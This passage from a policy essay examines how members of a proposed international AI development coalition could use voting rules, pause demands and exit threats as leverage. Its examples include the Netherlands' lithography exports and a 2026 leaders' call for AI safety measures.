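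Votes are harder to withdraw, but one member gains voting power only if others lose it, and the details of the voting rules can make a member's votes nearly worthless. Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them, and reserves 10% for countries in good standing. Other states and companies can buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of every 77 votes, or about 68%, and could pass major decisions by itself.

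The plan's main text prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could block a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. An ally negotiating such a treaty should care much more about that condition than about another 1% of the shares.

Unlike access, pace has to be the same for every member of the coalition. If one member wins a slowdown, the others can't ask for the same concession again, as they could with money, but those that want to go faster have to accept the delay. A pause also uses up the lead. If the coalition is seven months ahead and pauses for six, a rival that keeps working will be one month behind. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, because developers could use the time to deal with safety problems.

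A pause would also extend the period in which the project needs its suppliers. A partner that expects to lose its leverage once the lead is secure might therefore ask for a pause to keep that leverage as well as to improve safety. The lead member would find it hard to tell which reason mattered more.

### Would threats push for caution or speed?

Threats to leave could push a coalition in different directions, depending on what the member making them wants. On 21 September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries asked for binding safety measures on advanced AI, including mandatory testing and independent evaluation. Finland's president published their statement as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), the signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands.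 The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

Those four signatories are all founders in Forethought's plan. If the rule requiring two-thirds of the founders applied, they would have just enough votes to stop the project deploying a model they thought unsafe. They couldn't stop it training one, because the plan doesn't list starting a training run as a major decision, so a simple majority would decide. To slow training, they would have to persuade the United States or threaten to leave, and the Dutch threat would matter most.

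Signing the statement doesn't commit a government to slowing down, however. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the text doesn't outright suggest a slowdown. The signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds.

Canada signed the statement, and in October its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November published by Government.nl and the Prime Minister of Canada, combines the same aims, calling for AI that is safe and secure but also "widely available to all".

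Some funders hope that middle powers will use their leverage to promote caution. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on how these countries can help make the transition to advanced AI safe, including how they can build and use leverage.

The US government has taken the opposite position. The Jakarta Post reported that President Trump strongly opposed AI safety measures and vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. In a coalition, a government with this view could threaten to continue alone if its partners insisted on a pause. The threat would be believable if that government already had most of the computing power and the leading companies. Smaller members that feared a rival or were waiting for promised rewards might also resist a pause, but few of them could continue without the others.

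An actual exit can slow or speed up AI development, depending on the kind of agreement. A supplier that leaves a joint project takes an input away, which slows the work, while a member that leaves an agreement to limit AI becomes free to develop it without those limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement to limit AI, led by the United States and China. If either left, the other would have little reason to hold back.

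Finke recommends letting members leave such an agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this on how quickly an outsider could build a large data centre, which has taken about four months at the fastest. In a joint project, four months' notice would last for more than half of a seven-month lead, but the departing member could use that time to prepare to work with a rival.

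### Do alliances, domestic politics and fear matter more?

Asset specificity may explain much less about an AI coalition than about a rocket project. In Forethought's account of Intelsat, the United States chose to work with partners before consulting them and without substantial pressure from them. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that served developing countries. Hold-up theory doesn't explain why a state in such a strong position would offer its partners a share of control.

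Alliances can also discourage threats that seem strong. A Dutch government that resented losing access to American models could threaten to stop selling lithography machines to American chip factories. But it relies on the United States for military protection, and a quarrel over AI could damage that relationship. Hirschman would call part of this reluctance loyalty, and an economist could count it as an exit cost. But if everything a government cares about counts as an exit cost, the theory can explain any outcome afterwards, so it predicts very little.

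A partner that judges its leverage correctly may still fail, because domestic politics can lead the other government to ignore threats altogether. Leicht argues that the US government cut off Fable for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, it didn't seriously consider the effect on allies, and no economic incentive truly binds such an administration. He still thinks building leverage and mutual dependence is the allies' best chance, but he doesn't expect it to work in every scenario. British policy on ELDO and Concorde also changed after an election, when a new government wanted savings.

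Fear could outweigh the money at stake when a government decides whether to leave. Forethought expects that governments close to AGI would worry about total disempowerment and consider threats that now seem far-fetched, up to strikes on data centres. A government that saw a 1% chance of losing something worth $10 trillion would face an expected loss of $100 billion, more than three times the cost of the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. It might write off a data centre to leave a coalition it distrusted, or accept very bad terms to stay because being outside would frighten it more.

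None of these motives changes what a member can physically withhold. Fear might lead New Zealand and the Netherlands to make the same threat, but the other members would have much more reason to worry about the Dutch one because the Netherlands has more to withhold.
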